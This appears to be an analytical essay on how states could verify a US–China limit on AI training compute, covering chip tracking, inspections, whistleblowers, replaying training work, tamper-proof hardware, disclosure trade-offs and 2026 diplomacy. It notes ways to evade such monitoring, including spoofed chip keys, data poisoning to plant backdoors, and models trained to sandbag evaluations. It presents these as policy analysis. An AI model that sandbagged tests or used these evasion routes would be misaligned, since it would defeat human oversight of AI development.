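A missile silo is large, stays in one place and has no civilian purpose, so a state can count its rival's silos from space. Daley points out that a fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. An inspector who wanted to rule out weapons might have to learn how a company makes its vaccines.

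Fujimoto and Benz noted that such civilian uses helped prevent agreement on verifying compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and stockpiling these weapons. Governments also disagreed over commercial secrets, research on defences against biological attack, and export controls. Daley regards these as ordinary political disputes that the nature of the technology made harder to settle.

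A rival state can probably find a large training cluster, because the cluster needs thousands of chips, a large power supply and cooling equipment, and only a few companies can make the most advanced chips. The rival will struggle to tell what the cluster is for, since the same hardware may serve university research, a commercial chatbot, intelligence analysis and a weapons programme.

The proposed agreement concerns only the size of a training run, so monitors would not have to decide whether a model was military or civilian. They would still have to establish how much computation the run used, and the most reliable ways of doing so risk exposing the operator's secrets.

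### Finding the sites and counting the chips

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the monitors' work into two tasks, checking that each declared run is what the operator claims and checking that nobody is carrying out undeclared runs on known or hidden chips.

Satellites are mainly useful for finding hidden sites. If each chip in the example draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, the cluster needs about 14 megawatts. Satellite images may show the building, its cooling plant and its connection to the electricity grid, and a state can collect them without its rival's consent. The images can't show what the chips are computing, so a data centre that only answers customers' questions with a finished model may look much the same as one training a new model.

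Chip records could show whether any hardware is missing. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* recommends tracking chips rather than data centres, partly because few factories make the chips. Even a small gap in the records would matter. If a country had received a million advanced chips and monitors could account for 98 per cent of them, the other 20,000 would be enough for two clusters like the one in the example. The records would also have to cover chips that China makes for itself.

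A chip could help confirm its location by replying to signals from several servers. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within two milliseconds means the chip is at most 300 kilometres from the server. This works only if the reply comes from the right chip. MIRI warns that a well-resourced attacker could extract the secret key that identifies a chip and use it to reply from somewhere else.

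### Inspectors and insiders

Inspectors could start work almost immediately if both governments agreed. According to MIRI, they could count the chips in a data centre, look for signs of tampering and install cameras. They would need permission to enter, though, and would learn little from an inspection about sites they don't know exist.

Insiders may know about those sites. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, and also suggest staff interviews and ordinary intelligence work. If 200 people know about a secret run and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87 per cent. If only 20 people know, it falls to 18 per cent.

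It is generous to assume that staff decide independently whether to report, because a government that punishes whistleblowers can silence all its staff at once. Harack and colleagues think methods based on people are too unreliable to support an agreement alone. But states could set these methods up quickly, and a state planning to cheat would have to keep its team small, which would make a large secret run harder to organise.

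### Measuring the network and repeating the work

Chips that train a large model together must constantly exchange results, so they produce far more network traffic than most other work does. Monitors could record this traffic with devices attached to the cables, measure each machine's power use with meters, and check whether both matched the declared run. An agreement could also limit the speed of the connections between groups of chips, which would make large runs slower or impractical.

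MIRI suggests that monitors first watch some known work at a data centre to learn its normal patterns. This would work better with honest operators than with dishonest ones, who could disguise a run or find a way to train with less communication.

Monitors could get stronger evidence by repeating parts of the training run. The operator would save the model's weights at regular intervals, log the code and data used in between, and give the monitors a hash of each record so that they could detect later changes. The monitors would then choose intervals at random, repeat the computation on chips that both countries trusted, and compare the results with the saved weights.

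For example, a 90-day training run contains 64,800 two-minute intervals. If the operator had secretly used 10 per cent of them for another model and invented the records, checking 50 random intervals would have a 99.5 per cent chance (1 − 0.9^50) of finding at least one false record. A trusted cluster of only 100 similar chips could repeat those 50 intervals in about a week. But if a single interval were false, the same check would have less than a 0.1 per cent chance of finding it.

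These figures depend on a false record always failing the check. Baker and colleagues list ensuring this as an unsolved problem, because an operator might design code and data that produce the expected result when monitors repeat part of the work but hide what really happened. Ordinary variation between repeated computations could also make an honest record look false.

### Chips that report their own use

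*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip, or small group of chips, in a tamper-proof case with a second processor. Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip would pass through this processor, which could record the work and sign the record with a secret key. If anyone tried to open the case, the device would erase the key and could no longer produce valid signatures.

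In the example, the second processors in all 10,000 cases would combine their records into a single signed claim, such as "this model took less than 10^26 operations". The monitors could check the signature without learning the exact total, the code or the data. The devices could also confirm that no run above the threshold had ever taken place on a particular set of chips. Petrie and colleagues want the design to be fully open because both governments would need to examine it.

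The devices could also enforce rules, for example by blocking a large run from continuing without approval from several governments. This would strengthen the agreement but also give those governments power over other people's research. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge the potential for abuse and note that the devices could be limited to verification.

Some leading chips already have security features that can prove which software they are running. MIRI doubts that these would withstand an attack by a well-resourced state. Harack and colleagues report that nobody can check the entire structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it, so China and the United States would each have to trust that the other's manufacturers had left no secret function in the hardware.

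Separate monitoring devices may avoid this problem because they can use older, simpler chips, which the two countries could inspect or manufacture together. Harack and colleagues think such devices might take only months of focused work to develop. That may be true of a first version, but Baker and colleagues expect states to find ways around both kinds of technical monitoring until researchers make substantial progress.

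| Method | What it can establish | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and power supply | Where large data centres are | Usable now |
| Chip records | How many chips a state should have | Possible now, but states need to close gaps |
| Inspections | How many chips are at a known site | Possible now with consent |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Hidden sites or false declarations | Possible now, with uncertain reliability |
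| Network and power measurement | Whether activity matches the declaration | Needs development |
| Repeating sampled work | Whether the operator's records are true | Needs development |
| Chips with signed records | How much computation a run used | Basic features exist, but need much stronger security |

Harack and colleagues conclude that states could not verify compliance with rules on data-centre computation today, but probably could after five years of serious effort. They expect verification for AI-enabled weapons to remain limited even after that effort.

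### An offensive function added later

All these methods work best on large runs, but a state may need only a small one to turn a finished model into a weapon. A common estimate is that training takes about six operations for each parameter (or weight) and each token of training text. Fine-tuning a model with 70 billion parameters on a billion tokens therefore takes

6 × 70 billion × 1 billion ≈ 4 × 10^20 operations.

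This is about 74,000 times less than the original 90-day run. The 10,000-chip cluster could finish it in under two minutes, and a single machine with eight of the chips would take about a day and a half. To detect a run this small, the two countries would have to lower their threshold so far that every such machine in either country needed monitoring. Planting a backdoor can take even less computation. Training a model this size on the 250 poisoned documents in the research that Banerjee and Aarne cite would add about 10^17 operations, which the eight-chip machine could perform in under a minute.

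A state might not need extra training to give a model hacking skill, because an honestly declared general-purpose run could produce it, as it did in Claude Mythos Preview. Giving a model better tools, switching off its safeguards or stockpiling zero-days takes no training computation either. Washington could therefore learn from compute monitoring that China was building a large model, but might learn nothing about an offensive function added afterwards.

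Petrie and colleagues suggest extending the monitoring by having their devices encrypt a model's weights so that only other approved devices could run the model. Anyone who wanted to fine-tune it would then have to use monitored chips. This would help if the devices were secure and the state kept its models inside the system, but it would not cover open-weight models. Petrie and colleagues also concede that a device searching for software flaws cannot determine whether its owner intends to repair or exploit them.

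The agreement could also require tests of finished models, but a government might train its model to deliberately underperform on them. Petrie and colleagues describe guarding against this as a very difficult open problem.

### Why better monitoring can reveal more secrets

Any method that helps monitors learn more about a training run can also reveal more about the state conducting it. Chip counts show how much computing power the state could mobilise in a crisis. Records of faults and repairs show how reliable its hardware is, and network traffic may reveal how a company organises its training. Vaynman and another political scientist, Andrew Coe, think this conflict between openness and security helps explain why arms control is so rare.

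Daley argues that better technology can worsen the conflict, even if it lets monitors learn more from less intrusive measurements. The AI tools that detect an undeclared run in a data centre's power readings can also show, from the same readings, when a company starts its experiments and how long they last. Combined with satellite images, job advertisements and published research, the readings might reveal the company's plans for its next model. The other state can also store the readings and analyse them again later with more powerful tools.

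A government that fears monitoring will be used for spying will hand over less data. Its rival then becomes less certain that it is complying and demands more access, which increases that fear. Opponents of the agreement in either country can cite the remaining doubt to demand a higher standard of proof. In Daley's view, stronger monitoring can therefore leave the two countries with less room to agree.

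The failed talks on anti-satellite weapons followed a similar course. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that monitoring a ban would require both sides to cooperate, and that the information disclosed could put American military and civilian satellites at unacceptable risk. No state has yet monitored a rival's training runs, so extending this argument to AI remains a prediction. The argument is much stronger for raw network traffic than for a signed statement that a total is below a limit.

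### Limited disclosure and shared facilities

Daley proposes separating the evidence of compliance from everything else, which he calls *filterability*. The two countries would agree in advance what each instrument could collect and how long inspectors could keep the data. The monitored state could check what the instrument had recorded and passed on, so it would not have to rely on the inspectors to ignore what they saw.

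Even yes-or-no answers need limits. Suppose monitors may ask whether a run used fewer than *X* operations and can choose a new *X* each time. If they know the total is between zero and 10^26, they can start in the middle and halve the range with each answer. Ten answers would narrow the range to a width of about 10^23 operations, which is almost as informative as the exact total. With one fixed threshold, they would learn only whether the total was below it.

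Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that both countries would build, guard and inspect. For the run in the example, it might work like this:

1. During training, monitoring devices in the Chinese data centre produce hashes of the code, data and weights. China gives the hashes to the monitors but keeps the material secret.
2. Later, China sends the material to the neutral data centre in encrypted form.
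3. Computers there check that it matches the hashes, repeat some of the training and run any tests the two countries have agreed on. The United States can keep the content of its tests secret too.
4. Both governments receive the result, such as "the run used the declared amount of computation", but neither sees the other's material.

The same procedure would apply to American runs. It addresses much of Daley's concern about inspectors, because nobody would need to see the secret material. However, the building would hold some of the most valuable models in both countries, so both countries' intelligence services would have a strong reason to break into it. Harack and colleagues say research is still needed on how to design a site that could resist such attacks.

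They also recommend that governments keep AI facilities away from sensitive military equipment, so that visiting inspectors would be less likely to see unrelated secrets. Either country could do this for new data centres without waiting for an agreement.

Daley accepts that limited disclosure would help, but not that it would end the conflict. Cryptography can restrict what a particular device reveals, but not what an intelligence agency learns from other sources. He cites work that measured and reduced disclosure in six narrow verification tasks, far short of a system that could withstand a hostile state.

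He also proposes that a panel of experts trusted by both countries test the monitoring methods. The panel would publish its conclusions and its confidence in them, but keep secret the details of how the methods might be evaded. The closest precedent is the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing methods that governments later used to verify compliance with the treaty banning all nuclear tests. An AI panel would have to work much faster, because a method could be out of date within a few years.

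### How much doubt a government can accept

Experts can estimate how often a method would miss a violation, but governments decide how much risk to accept. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Inspections mattered because seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but the science did not determine either number. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

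The acceptable risk depends on what a state could gain by cheating. Petrie and colleagues use a simple model to suggest that an agreement would be stable if a cheater had at most a 75 per cent chance of winning the race, uncontrolled competition carried at least a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, and winning were not much more than 1.5 times as valuable as keeping the existing balance of power.

A rough calculation shows why these conditions fit together. Give the existing balance a value of 1, victory a value of 1.5, and defeat or catastrophe a value of 0. The expected value of cheating is then

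0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5 ≈ 1.01,

almost exactly the value of keeping the agreement. If quicker detection reduced the cheater's chance of winning to 50 per cent, the result would fall to about 0.68 and cheating would be a bad choice. But if victory were worth three times as much as the existing balance, the result would be 1.35 even with the quicker detection. Monitoring may make cheating less rewarding, but it can't save an agreement if one side expects victory to be worth far more than the present balance.

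### US–China talks since September 2026

The US and Chinese governments have begun to discuss AI risks but have not announced any agreement to declare or monitor training runs. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports the main result of their September summit, a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* adds that China's foreign ministry confirmed both the channel and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits.

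On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). This could help build the shared technical knowledge that Daley wants, but it would not give either country access to the other's data centres.

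Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that the Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but that neither side announced a major breakthrough. At the wider Asia-Pacific summit that day, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). A limited agreement between the two countries would not necessarily conflict with that position.

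The next day Bessent described a further understanding. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". He did not explain how either country would check this, and an inspector would face the same difficulties as with individual drones.

HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that new US rules require licences to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies based in the United States. Washington wants to stop Chinese companies from using American chips in data centres abroad. The licences may improve American records of where those chips are. But Bessent also said that China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it could still buy as it tried to develop its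 own. If it succeeds, American sales records will cover less of its computing power.

Even the incident channel needs more work. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, technology analyst Paul Triolo says each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to share and assign technical staff to handle them. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the US-China relationship can support.

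Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. Whatever they decide, either government could require its own companies to report large training runs without waiting for the other. Daley's agreement would depend on such reports, and collecting them at home first would show how accurately companies can measure their runs, before a rival has to rely on the figures.
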